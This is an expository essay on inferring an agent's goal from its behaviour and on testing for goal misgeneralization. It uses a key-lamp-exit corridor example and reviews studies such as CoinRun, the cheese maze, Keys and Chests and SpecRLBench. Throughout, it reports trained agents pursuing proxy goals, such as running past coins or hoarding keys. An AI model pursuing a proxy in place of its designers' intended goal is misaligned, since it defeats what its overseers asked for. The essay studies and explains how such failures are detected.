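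The reasoning behind this is often sound. If the person had wanted only to leave, and had eleven ways to do it, seeing the same one every time would be a strange coincidence. But here there was only one way to leave, because the key and the lamp are on the only path. The robot can stop at the entrance, the key, the lamp or the exit, so only four traces can occur: the empty one, a, ab and abc.

| Goal | Traces admitted, of all 16 | Traces admitted, of the 4 possible in the corridor |
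|---|---|---|
| "True" | 16 | 4 |
| F a | 11 | 3 |
| F b | 11 | 2 |
| F c | 11 | 1 |
| F c with "a before c" (intended) | 4 | 1 |
| "Key, then lamp, then exit" | 1 | 1 |

If the learner uses the last column as the count, all fifteen goals that require the exit have the same likelihood, including the intended goal, the full order and F c. Repeated walks still make goals such as F b less probable, because someone who wanted only the lamp could have stopped there. But even a thousand walks would not change the relative probabilities of the fifteen. A learner with a prior like Shah and colleagues' would still choose the full order, while one whose prior favours short formulas would choose F c.

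Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues build the environment into the likelihood. For each formula, let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it, and let q be the chance that someone choosing actions at random in the same environment would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the formula's score is

exp(n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

and otherwise it is zero. The expression in square brackets measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from that of random action. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, p is 1 and the score is (1/q)ⁿ, so this is the counting rule again with a better count.

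In the corridor, a robot that reaches the exit by random steps has already passed the key and the lamp. The chance q is therefore the same for all fifteen goals. The score is also the same, so it does not favour the strictest of several nested formulas, as it usually would. Shah and colleagues point out that their likelihood matches this one if demonstrators almost always succeed and if random action satisfies each constraint with probability one half, independently of the others. The second assumption fails in the corridor, because a robot that reaches the exit has always lit the lamp.

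A formula can also score well when some demonstrations violate it. Suppose random action satisfies a loose formula half the time and a strict one a tenth of the time. If all five demonstrations satisfy the loose formula, it scores 2⁵ = 32. If only four of the five satisfy the strict one, it still scores about 910. This is useful when demonstrators make mistakes, but it means that a strict formula can outscore a loose one even when a demonstration violates the strict one.

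Random action is also an odd model of a person. In an open room where the key and the lamp lie on the straight line from the door to the exit, someone wandering at random would rarely collect both in order on the way out. So q is small for the full order, and a few straight walks make that order look very probable as the goal. But a person who wanted only to leave would take the same line. The likelihood accounts for how easily random action satisfies a formula in that environment, but not for an efficient person satisfying it on the way to another goal.

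Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, identify another limit. The earlier likelihood formula is valid only if each action has one possible result or the demonstrator fixes all the actions in advance. Otherwise, it models the demonstrator as too optimistic, not expecting to slip. Their example is a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They derive a likelihood for such cases, in which the demonstrator responds to what has happened so far. Each step in the corridor has one possible result, so the correction would change nothing there.

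### Tests on waypoints, a dinner table and air combat

Shah and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents that had to visit points on a map and avoid threats. They moved the threats for every demonstration, and a threat close to a point made that point inaccessible. There were three tasks:

- visit four points in a fixed order;
- visit five points, three of them in a fixed order;
- visit five points in any order.

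They measured success by similarity, the number of constraints that the learned and true formulas share divided by the number that appear in either.

With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was the most probable one on the task with no required order and among the five most probable on the task with a partial order. Since the likelihood rises with every extra ordering that the demonstrations obey, the agents in these runs must have visited the free points in different orders. On the fully ordered task, the learner recovered the exact formula, given enough demonstrations, when it used the prior that cuts a row into pieces. With the prior that arranges events in trees, it had still not recovered every ordering after 30 demonstrations.

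They also compared their likelihood with a simpler one that gives the same score to every formula that fits, however strict. The simpler one put too much weight on short, uninformative formulas. But they reported this comparison only for the fully ordered task, where the strictest order was correct, and with a prior restricted to complete orders. The comparison shows that favoring strict formulas helps when the true goal is strict. It doesn't measure how often favoring them leads a learner to treat an accidental pattern in the demonstrations as part of the goal, which is the danger in the corridor.

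In the dinner-table experiment, six people gave a total of 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces, depending on the menu, while avoiding a centrepiece. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from the centrepiece, place every piece the menu required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the row-cutting prior, the true formula was among the top five for every number of demonstrations tested. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon.

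People broke this rule in only 4 of the 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues set the penalty for a violation so that it would cancel about four demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The four violations therefore cancel about 16 of the 67 demonstrations that satisfied the rule, which leaves about 51 in its favour. The demonstrations varied just enough to show that the rule was false, but the learner's tolerance for mistakes outweighed that evidence. With the same data and likelihood, the learner gave different answers under different priors.

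Shah and colleagues report similarity of over 90% between learned and true formulas. The true dinner-table formula has twelve constraints, counting the implied order of the large plate and the bowl, so the version with the false fork rule still scores 12/13, or 92%. Shah and colleagues regard extra orderings as harmless because obeying them does not lead to incorrect behaviour. This is true when the fork and spoon are both within reach, but if the spoon is ready and the fork is still in the dishwasher, the robot waits for the fork before placing the spoon.

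Their last test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert acting as mission commander had marked as achieving or failing three objectives. When trained on successes alone, their method rejected 63% of the failures for two of the objectives and all of them for the third. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, accepted every failure. In effect it had learned the formula "true", which the shortest-formula rule also picks in the corridor. When failures were included in training, the transformer did better than their method on two of the three objectives. These results don't show which goals neural networks tend to learn in general.

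The formulas learned in this test include unnecessary conditions, like the lamp in the corridor example. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula required that, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither is necessary for keeping losses low. Shah and colleagues explain that the model included these conditions because they frequently occurred when the objective was achieved. The data included failed exercises, but the 24 exercises evidently had too few in which losses stayed low and the attack did not go ahead.

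## Designing an environment in which the remaining goals lead to different behaviour

Fifteen goals send the robot down the corridor in the same way, so more runs there cannot show which one it has, and the person has to change the building. They pick two goals that the evidence has not yet separated and look for a layout in which the best plan for one violates the other. They run the robot in that layout, rule out the goals that do not match what it does, and repeat until only the intended goal is left. That goal is still F c with "a before c", meaning "take the key and then leave".

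The best plan for a goal is the lowest-cost run that satisfies its formula in a given layout. Chou and colleagues assume that their demonstrator solves the problem of finding this plan. A new layout changes the costs and physical limits but not the formula, so two goals that had the same best plan may now have different ones.

A small change to the environment can be enough to make the remaining goals lead to different behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this with a reward learned from demonstrations on a grid of coloured tiles. On the original grid, a robot maximising that reward recharges and stays out of the lava. After they remove one recharging tile, the path that maximises the same reward goes through the lava.

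### An open room

The new layout needs a route to the exit that avoids the key, but this alone doesn't reveal every wrong goal. Under the goal F c with F a, for example, the robot must visit both the exit and the key, in either order. The walk between the two is equally long either way, so the robot will visit the exit first exactly when the exit is nearer to its starting point than the key is.

So the person puts the robot in an open room with the exit close by and the key far away. The walking distances are:

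- start to exit (c) 1, start to lamp (b) 2, start to key (a) 3;
- exit to lamp 2, exit to key 3, key to lamp 3.

These distances fit on a four-by-four grid if the robot may step diagonally. The robot starts in one corner. The exit is one square away along one wall, the lamp is two squares away along the other, and the key is in the opposite corner. A run ends only when the robot stops, so the robot can go to the exit and come back in. Going to the exit and then the key (ca) takes 1 + 3 = 4 steps, while the reverse order (ac) takes 3 + 3 = 6.

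All fifteen candidates require F c, so the table lists only what each adds to it.

| Added to F c | Cheapest plan | Cost | Meets the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | c | 1 | No |
| a before b | c | 1 | No |
| F b | cb | 3 | No |
| F a | ca | 4 | No |
| F a, a before b | ca | 4 | No |
| b before c | bc | 4 | No |
| F a, F b | cba | 6 | No |
| F b, a before b | cab | 7 | No |
| F a, b before c | bca | 7 | No |
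| a before c (intended) | ac | 6 | Yes |
| a before b, a before c | ac | 6 | Yes |
| F b, a before c | abc, acb or bac | 8 | Yes |
| F b, a before b, a before c | abc or acb | 8 | Yes |
| a before c, b before c | abc or bac | 8 | Yes |
| All three orderings | abc | 8 | Yes |

The shortest plans for nine candidate goals violate the intended goal, and those for the other six satisfy it. This result depends on the robot planning well. A robot that wants all three events with the key before the lamp fails the test by choosing cab, which takes 7 steps, but abc takes 8 and would pass. For the goal "F a, b before c", bca is also one step shorter than the passing plans. A robot with either goal that plans slightly less efficiently could pass by accident, so it would be safer to move the exit and the key further apart.

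### Removing the lamp

Four of the six remaining goals also require the robot to visit the lamp. An observer who watches the whole route can already see this, because a robot with one of those four goals walks 8 steps and visits the lamp, whereas a robot with the intended goal walks 6 and doesn't. But if the observer only learns whether the run met the intended goal, the result is the same for all six.

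Removing the lamp from the room splits the remaining goals into two groups. The intended goal and the similar goal that adds "a before b" still lead to ac. The other four become impossible to satisfy, so the robot's behaviour under them depends on how it was programmed. Suppose it stays at the entrance when its planner finds no route.

The robot stays put because its goal includes a lamp and the lamp is gone. It can still walk to the key and the exit, as it did when the lamp was there. To an observer, who sees a robot with an easy task in an open room not moving, this looks like a capability failure. The observer can check by putting the lamp back.

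### A corridor in a different order

The intended goal and its twin differ only in whether the lamp may come on before the robot has the key. In a corridor where the robot passes the lamp, then the key, then the exit, a robot with the intended goal walks straight through and produces bac. A robot with the twin cannot reach the key without breaking "a before b", so it stays at the entrance. After this third test, of the fifteen goals, only the intended one remains.

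None of the layouts would have been enough alone. The counts below treat each layout as a separate test of all fifteen candidates.

| Layout | Plan meets the intended goal | Plan breaks it | Goal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor (a, b, c) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Open room without the lamp | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Corridor in the order b, a, c | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The room without the lamp and the reordered corridor together isolate the intended goal, so the first open room is not strictly necessary. It is still worth running because five goals that become impossible without the lamp lead to a visibly wrong route when the lamp is present, and a wrong route is easier to interpret than a robot standing still.

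No single layout can rule out both "F b, a before c" and the twin when the robot has the intended goal, so at least two layouts are needed. Any run that meets the intended goal satisfies "F b, a before c" if the lamp comes on before the robot has the key, and satisfies the twin if the lamp comes on later or never. Both goals are stricter than the intended one, so a run that is optimal for the intended goal is also optimal for whichever of them it satisfies. A robot with that stricter goal might therefore behave the same way.

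If the person watches the robot's route, the environment doesn't need to make any goal impossible. Suppose the reordered corridor has a side passage around the lamp that adds two steps. A robot with the intended goal walks past the lamp, while a robot with the stricter twin goal takes the side passage. Both fetch the key and leave, which satisfies the intended goal, so only the detour distinguishes them.

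### Distinguishing levels

Research on neural agents has definitions for the same idea. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call each layout a level. Write φ for the true goal, ψ for the proxy, and V^φ(π; E) for the average return that a policy π earns in level E when φ sets the reward. They define two kinds of level:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal: argmax V^ψ(π; E) ⊆ argmax V^φ(π; E).
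- A level is possibly C-distinguishing, for a constant C ≥ 0, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns more than C less than the best possible return under the true goal.

If a run receives a reward of 1 for satisfying the goal, multiplied by 0.999 for every step (the discount Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in their experiments), the optimal policies are the shortest plans. The original corridor is non-distinguishing for F c and the intended goal because abc is the only optimal plan for both. In the open room, the best plan for F c receives a reward of 0 under the intended goal, where the maximum is 0.999⁶, or about 0.994.

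The constant C determines whether detours count. In the open room, a robot with the strict order "key, then lamp, then exit" meets the intended goal in 8 steps instead of 6, which loses about 0.002. The room is therefore distinguishing for this proxy when C = 0, but neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing when C = 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that such in-between cases can appear whenever C is above zero.

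Whether a room is distinguishing can depend on which goal is the true one and which is the proxy. In the open room, the strict order has one best plan, abc. The looser goal, which requires the key and the lamp before the exit in either order, has two, abc and bac. If the looser goal is the true one, the room is non-distinguishing, because a robot pursuing the strict order chooses abc, which is also optimal for the looser goal. If the strict order is the true one, the room is distinguishing, because a robot pursuing the looser goal might choose bac and break the strict order. The definition includes the word "possibly" because that robot might also choose abc, which satisfies both goals.

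Abdel Sadek and colleagues want it this way because they care about what training does to a policy that pursues the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally earns full reward in a non-distinguishing level, so training there does not penalize it. Whether a policy that pursues the true goal would score badly on the proxy does not affect this.

The asymmetry is clearest when one of the goals is impossible. One of their environments is a maze in which a mouse's true goal is to reach a piece of cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. If walls cut off the cheese instead, every policy is optimal for the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. By the same reasoning, the room without the lamp is distinguishing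 for any proxy that requires the lamp. But the definition guarantees only that some proxy-optimal behaviour is bad, so the robot might still have picked up the key and left if it had wandered instead of staying at the entrance.

A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change in how often such levels occur. Levels are C-distinguishing with probability α in training and with a larger probability β in deployment. The worrying case has α near 0 and β near 1, as when a robot trains only in the original corridor and then works in open rooms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this set-up to compare training methods. Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the pair of goals, so a set of training rooms may contain many distinguishing levels for one proxy and none for another. For example, corridors in the order b, a, c would count against the twin but not against F c, however many the set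 contained.

### What a passed test leaves open

The three tests isolate the intended goal among the fifteen candidates in the corridor's formula language, but a goal outside that language can pass all of them. For example, F(a ∧ F c), unlike the intended goal, lets the robot pass the exit before it has the key, provided it passes the exit again afterwards. In both versions of the open room, the shortest plan for this goal is ac, at 6 steps, because cac takes 7. In the reordered corridor, the goal leads to bac. To expose it, the person needs a layout where the short route to the key passes the exit and a longer route avoids it. There, a robot with this goal walks past the exit to fetch the key and then comes back, whereas a robot with the intended goal takes the longer route.

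A test also cannot separate goals that differ only over something absent from the test. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who designs a reward for a robot named Rob and checks his behaviour in places without lava. The paper points out that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so Alice may well have wanted that penalty even though she did not write it. If Rob later reaches lava, her successful tests are no evidence that he should drive through it.

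Even when the designer knows which two goals to tell apart, a neural network's behaviour in one layout is a poor guide to its behaviour in similar layouts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each of their trained mouse agents in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some did well for most positions but had "blind spots" where they failed. A planner with a fixed formula has no such blind spots because it computes the best route anew each time.

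### Finding separating layouts automatically

The room is small enough for a computer to check all 43,680 ways of placing the robot, key, lamp and exit on different squares of a four-by-four grid. For each placement, it finds the optimal plans for the fifteen goals and checks which of them violate the intended goal. It then keeps the placements that rule out the most goals.

Larger problems require a way to choose the next experiment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) offer one for an observer who wants to learn an agent's reward and can choose the environments it acts in. After each experiment, the observer keeps only the rewards under which the observed behaviour was optimal. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on the way is worth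 a little too. Moving the walls so that the paths to x and y diverge reveals that y is rewarding. Another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, shows that the agent will sometimes settle for y.

For each available environment, they find the behaviour that would rule out the fewest goals, and they pick the environment where that number is highest. For the fifteen goals, with the observer watching whole routes, this is the open room, where the least informative walk, abc, leaves four goals. In the room without the lamp, or in the reordered corridor, the robot's behaviour could leave as many as nine. If the robot walks ac in the open room, only the intended goal and its twin remain, and the reordered corridor separates them.

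Amin and Singh prove that this rule learns nearly as much as the best possible strategy, using more experiments by only a logarithmic factor. The rule usually can't be computed exactly, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards. They tested it on ten-by-ten mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5, half the full range. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also argues that several environments help, because seeing an agent in the same state under different dynamics can be crucial for telling the true reward from other plausible ones.

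All this assumes a list of candidate goals to compare. Without one, a search can look directly for layouts where the robot does badly, but it needs a suitable measure of failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried searching for the levels with the lowest return. In most runs on the cheese maze, walls cut off the cheese in around 80% of the levels the search collected, compared with about 18% when they generated levels at random with the cheese in the corner. Searching for high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the robot's own, avoids this problem because an impossible level has zero regret. In the corridor example, removing the exit gives the lowest possible return but zero regret, while the open room gives a robot whose only goal is F c a regret of 0.994.

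The search must also be able to make the change that causes the goals to produce different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues edited levels at random. If the cheese was in the corner, adding walls or moving the mouse left it there, so the level stayed non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese to a random square usually made the level distinguishing. In the robot's building, the starting point also matters, because the exit has to be nearer to it than the key is. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the robot propose such edge cases to its designer, who then revises the reward.

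If designers already know which order of events they want to see, they can compute a layout instead of searching for one. Badithela and Murray (2021) describe a way to do this in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*. Given a map, a goal and a list of waypoints, their method finds which moves to block so that the only way to the goal visits the waypoints in order. It models the map as a flow network in which each permitted move can carry one unit of flow. An integer program then blocks every shortcut while keeping as much flow as possible between consecutive waypoints, so the agent still has as many separate routes as the test allows. Their motivating case is a driving competition in which organisers used barriers and parked cars to make a vehicle reverse and pull in several times before it could park.

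With the lamp and then the key as waypoints, their method would turn the open room into something like the reordered corridor. With the order reversed, it would rebuild the original corridor, where a robot whose only goal is to leave produces the perfect run abc. The method can therefore make an agent show a behaviour while hiding the goal that produced it.

Some maps have no such layout. Badithela and Murray give a small example where an agent at the first waypoint can always go straight to the goal. They conclude that the test has to react to the agent, for example with a door that closes once the robot has the key. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes how to compute reactive tests from a formula and applies the method to a satellite component. These tests are guaranteed to reveal certain simple faults. For more complicated faults,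 the argument that they work depends on hypotheses borrowed from software testing.

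## Finding out which goal a neural agent has learned

A trained network contains no explicit formula for its goal, so researchers usually train it where several goals produce the same behaviour, then observe it in an environment where those goals produce different behaviour.

### Scoring one run for several goals

Suppose a network learns to steer the robot in the corridor. It earns 1 for taking the key and then leaving, multiplied by 0.999 for every step. After training, the experimenter fixes the network's weights and puts it in the open room, where the exit is nearer than the key. The experimenter scores each run with both the training reward and a reward for the suspected proxy, here F c (eventually leaving). The last column of the table gives the scores under a reward for the strict order.

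| Run in the open room | Steps | "Key, then exit" (intended) | F c | "Key, then lamp, then exit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 6 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| abc | 8 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Wanders until time runs out | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that walks straight out without the key and one that wanders until time runs out both get an intended score of zero. The first is a case of goal misgeneralization and can be distinguished from the second, a capability failure, by its higher score on the proxy goal, F c. The proxy score isn't enough on its own either, because every run that takes the key and leaves is also a run that leaves, so ac scores almost as well on F c as c does. Only a low intended score together with a high proxy score is evidence of a wrong goal.

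If the proxy is stricter than the intended goal, it is hard to tell which one the robot learned, even from both scores together, because a robot that pursues the full order scores 0.992 on everything.

A row of zeros is also hard to interpret, because a robot that walked competently to the lamp and stopped there would score zero in every column. Shah and colleagues therefore count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the model gets a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. Without the word "non-trivial", every model would meet this condition, because every run satisfies the formula "true".

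The experimenter then repeats the training with new random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the random events during training. A thousand test runs of one agent describe only that agent, so the experimenter has to train many agents to estimate how often this kind of training produces this goal. Ten is a small sample, because if a training method produced some other goal a quarter of the time, all ten agents would still leave without the key in about 6% of such experiments.

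### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues built four such tests from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels at random. Their agents saw only the pixels of the current frame and had no memory of earlier frames. Unless stated otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

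"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted a test run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. It counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and measured these failures on the training levels. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so the baseline was how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it slightly less often than this baseline implies, so the coin may have had a weak effect on them. Displacing the coin in 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer.

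The first maze has the same structure. A mouse is trained to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse goes to the corner anyway. It does this even if the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner during training.

In both games the agent could rely on position instead of the object. The second maze prevents this by putting the training reward, a yellow diagonal line, at a random place. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The training reward does not determine which object is correct, because it rewarded yellow lines and the test maze has none, so Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in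 *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze agents favoured shape over colour and that preferences depended on the whole training history.

Keys and Chests is the closest of the four to the corridor because it involves two kinds of event in a fixed order. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

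The agent also earned much less in the test mazes than in training, but the two rewards may not be directly comparable. An agent can earn at most one reward per key in a training maze and one per chest in a test maze, so if those numbers differ, even a perfect agent's reward would change. The regret measure from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would avoid this problem. In Keys and Chests, the detours are better evidence of the agent's goal than the drop in reward.

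Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in every experiment was consistent across several seeds.

### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun results fit proxies other than "run to the end of the level." The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that was always next to the coin in training. These two wrong goals produce the same behavior in training and in the ordinary test, so Langosco and colleagues needed another environment to tell them apart.

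The training algorithm uses two networks, an actor and a critic, that share the same layers for processing images. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Researchers can therefore check the critic's predictions separately from the actor's behaviour.

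The researchers first compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an actor that shared the critic's goal would stop at the wall or come back to it. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pick up a wrong goal in this way even if the critic had learned the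 true one.

The experiment gives a good answer about which proxy fits the actor, but only between the two it compared. Always moving right is also a very simple rule, close to the memorized habits that the comparison of agents and devices was meant to exclude. It looks like a goal because the character jumps, waits and dodges in order to keep moving right.

### Tasks that depend on order and time

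Shah and colleagues' agent that follows a partner through coloured spheres is the clearest temporal case. Each world is 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres, and the correct order is drawn at random at the start of each episode. In training, an expert partner sometimes shows the order and then disappears partway through, so the agent has to remember the order. The agent earns reward only for its own visits, not for staying close to its partner. However, training also includes an objective of predicting the partner's position, which pushes the network to keep track of it.

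The rewarded order changes from one episode to the next, so no formula about particular spheres describes this task. Someone listing candidate goals would need other propositions, such as "the agent enters the sphere that is next in the rewarded order" and "the agent enters the sphere that its partner entered last". These events coincide when the partner is an expert, but not when it is the anti-expert, which always heads for a wrong sphere. A list based only on the colours of the spheres would have missed the goal the agent pursued.

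Over 100 tests with the anti-expert, the agent scored far worse than a random policy, and such consistent failure suggests some competence. It is less clear whether the case meets Shah and colleagues' own stricter definition. With a misleading partner, the agent has to find the right order by trial and error to achieve the intended goal, but the capabilities they list for it are moving around the world and imitating others. They argue that the agent could in principle notice its penalties, which is weaker than showing that it can search for the right order.

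In another of their examples, the separating environment is the same room later in the episode. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid gets 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept collecting shields and missed apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen rooms without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

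They trained ten seeds for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. The behavior of the agents trained on short episodes fell between the two goals. These agents collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would, but more than the agents trained on long episodes. Classifying them as having learned either the intended goal or the proxy would have been inaccurate.

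Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for each unknown and then answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. At least three rules fit them:

- ask one question per unknown, then answer;
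- ask exactly two questions, then answer;
- ask at least one question, then answer.

The researchers tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random sets of examples for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions, so it had not learned to ask exactly two. With none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before working out 6 + 2, even though the prompt said that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. Its behaviour fits a rule of one question per unknown, with a minimum of one. In the notation of the corridor example, it satisfied F question and "question before answer", constraints that all ten examples obeyed by accident.

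Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they caution that such examples provide little evidence about how often it occurs. The sphere agent is an exception, since other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

### CoinRun again

CoinRun is the experiment others have repeated most directly. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with a different algorithm and a network that has memory, kept the weights with the highest training reward for each seed, and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. The agents again ran to the end. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had collected the visible coins by accident. This is consistent with agents that have no preference for the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues' baseline did not rule out a weak one.

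*CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. Its standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, and the paper suggests the whole difference may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. A small lead on the intended score may therefore reflect better survival, because an agent that stays alive longer passes more coins. A second agent, which kept learning on the test levels without reward, did generalize to the coin.

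In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal states of CoinRun agents while studying whether the agents could learn to ask for help. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't recognise coins, and its failure doesn't reflect a preference for the end of the level over the coin. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this failure counts as goal misgeneralization then depends on how quickly the agent could learn to recognise the coin with a little extra training. Langosco and colleagues' looser definition covers the case either way.

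### Inferring a formula from the agent's own runs

A researcher could record the agent's runs as traces and apply the methods that infer goals from demonstrations, instead of guessing a proxy and scoring it. These methods return every formula that fits the traces, including ones nobody thought to score.

Observing the agent in the training corridor adds no information about its goal. Training made the agent reproduce the person's ambiguous behaviour, so its trace is also abc, and the same 40 goals fit it. Assuming that the agent takes no unnecessary steps leaves the same 15.

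Suppose the agent in the open room goes straight to the exit, giving the trace c. Of the six constraints that hold on abc, only F c and "a before b" also hold on c, the latter because the lamp never comes on. Four goals fit both runs, and two of them require the exit, F c alone and F c with "a before b". The inference correctly rules out the intended goal but does not determine which of these two the agent pursues. Distinguishing them takes a third layout, such as a corridor where the lamp comes before the key.

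The person marked their demonstration as a success, but the researcher doesn't know whether an agent's run achieved the agent's goal, because that goal is what they are trying to find. Suppose the robot gets stuck at the lamp in the open room, giving the trace b. The shortest formula, apart from "true", that fits both abc and b is F b, so the inferred goal would be to reach the lamp, even though the robot only got stuck there. Assuming efficiency helps, since a robot that wanted only the lamp would not have walked on to the exit in the corridor. Under that assumption, no goal on the list fits both runs, which is a useful warning that one of them may have been a failure.

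Pooling traces from different agents is also a mistake. If an agent trained with one seed produces c in the open room and an agent trained with another produces ac, the only constraints that hold on c, ac and abc are again F c and "a before b". The pooled result misdescribes the second agent, which may have learned the right goal.

Even runs of a single agent may not reflect the same goal. Shah and colleagues define a goal relative to a setting, so a model can have one set of goals consistent with its behavior in training and another in the test, with no single goal that explains both. Combining a trace from the corridor with one from the room assumes that the agent pursued the same goal in both places.

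Langosco and colleagues' formal definition allows a similar inference, applying Bayes' rule to rewards instead of formulas. In their grid test, each candidate reward was for reaching one particular square, and the list of candidates included every accessible square. The list was complete because the researchers had also generated the trajectories. For CoinRun, the inference could identify "keep moving right" only if that goal were already on the list.

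### Agents that receive a formula as input

In another line of research, the agent receives a temporal formula as part of its input, so it does not have to guess the task. Researchers train it on many formulas and then give it new ones. They know the intended goal exactly, and a program can check whether each run satisfied it, but they remain uncertain how the network interprets a formula.

In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods. One of their environments, LetterWorld, is a grid of letters, and a formula might require the agent to reach one letter while avoiding another. They sampled some test formulas from the training distribution and others from outside it, typically with longer sequences or new structures. Every figure is an average over five seeds with 100 runs each.

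| Method | Success, familiar kinds of formula | Success, new kinds | Broke a prohibition, new kinds | Ran out of time, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 0% | 6% |

The last column is the percentage left after subtracting successes and violations. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to representations that do not capture unfamiliar formulas, which is plausible. But we cannot tell from these figures whether an agent failed because it pursued another goal. Suppose the formula requires reaching three letters in order. An agent gets the same result whether it reaches two of them and circles near the third, reaches none, or competently carries out some simpler formula from its training, so any of these could explain the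 76% timeout rate.

Guo and colleagues score each run only for the formula the agent received. Also scoring the run for related formulas would supply the missing second return. These could include the original formula with its last step removed, its prohibition dropped, or two steps swapped, as well as the most similar formulas from training. The benchmark already reports at each time step which propositions hold, so the extra scoring would need no new training.

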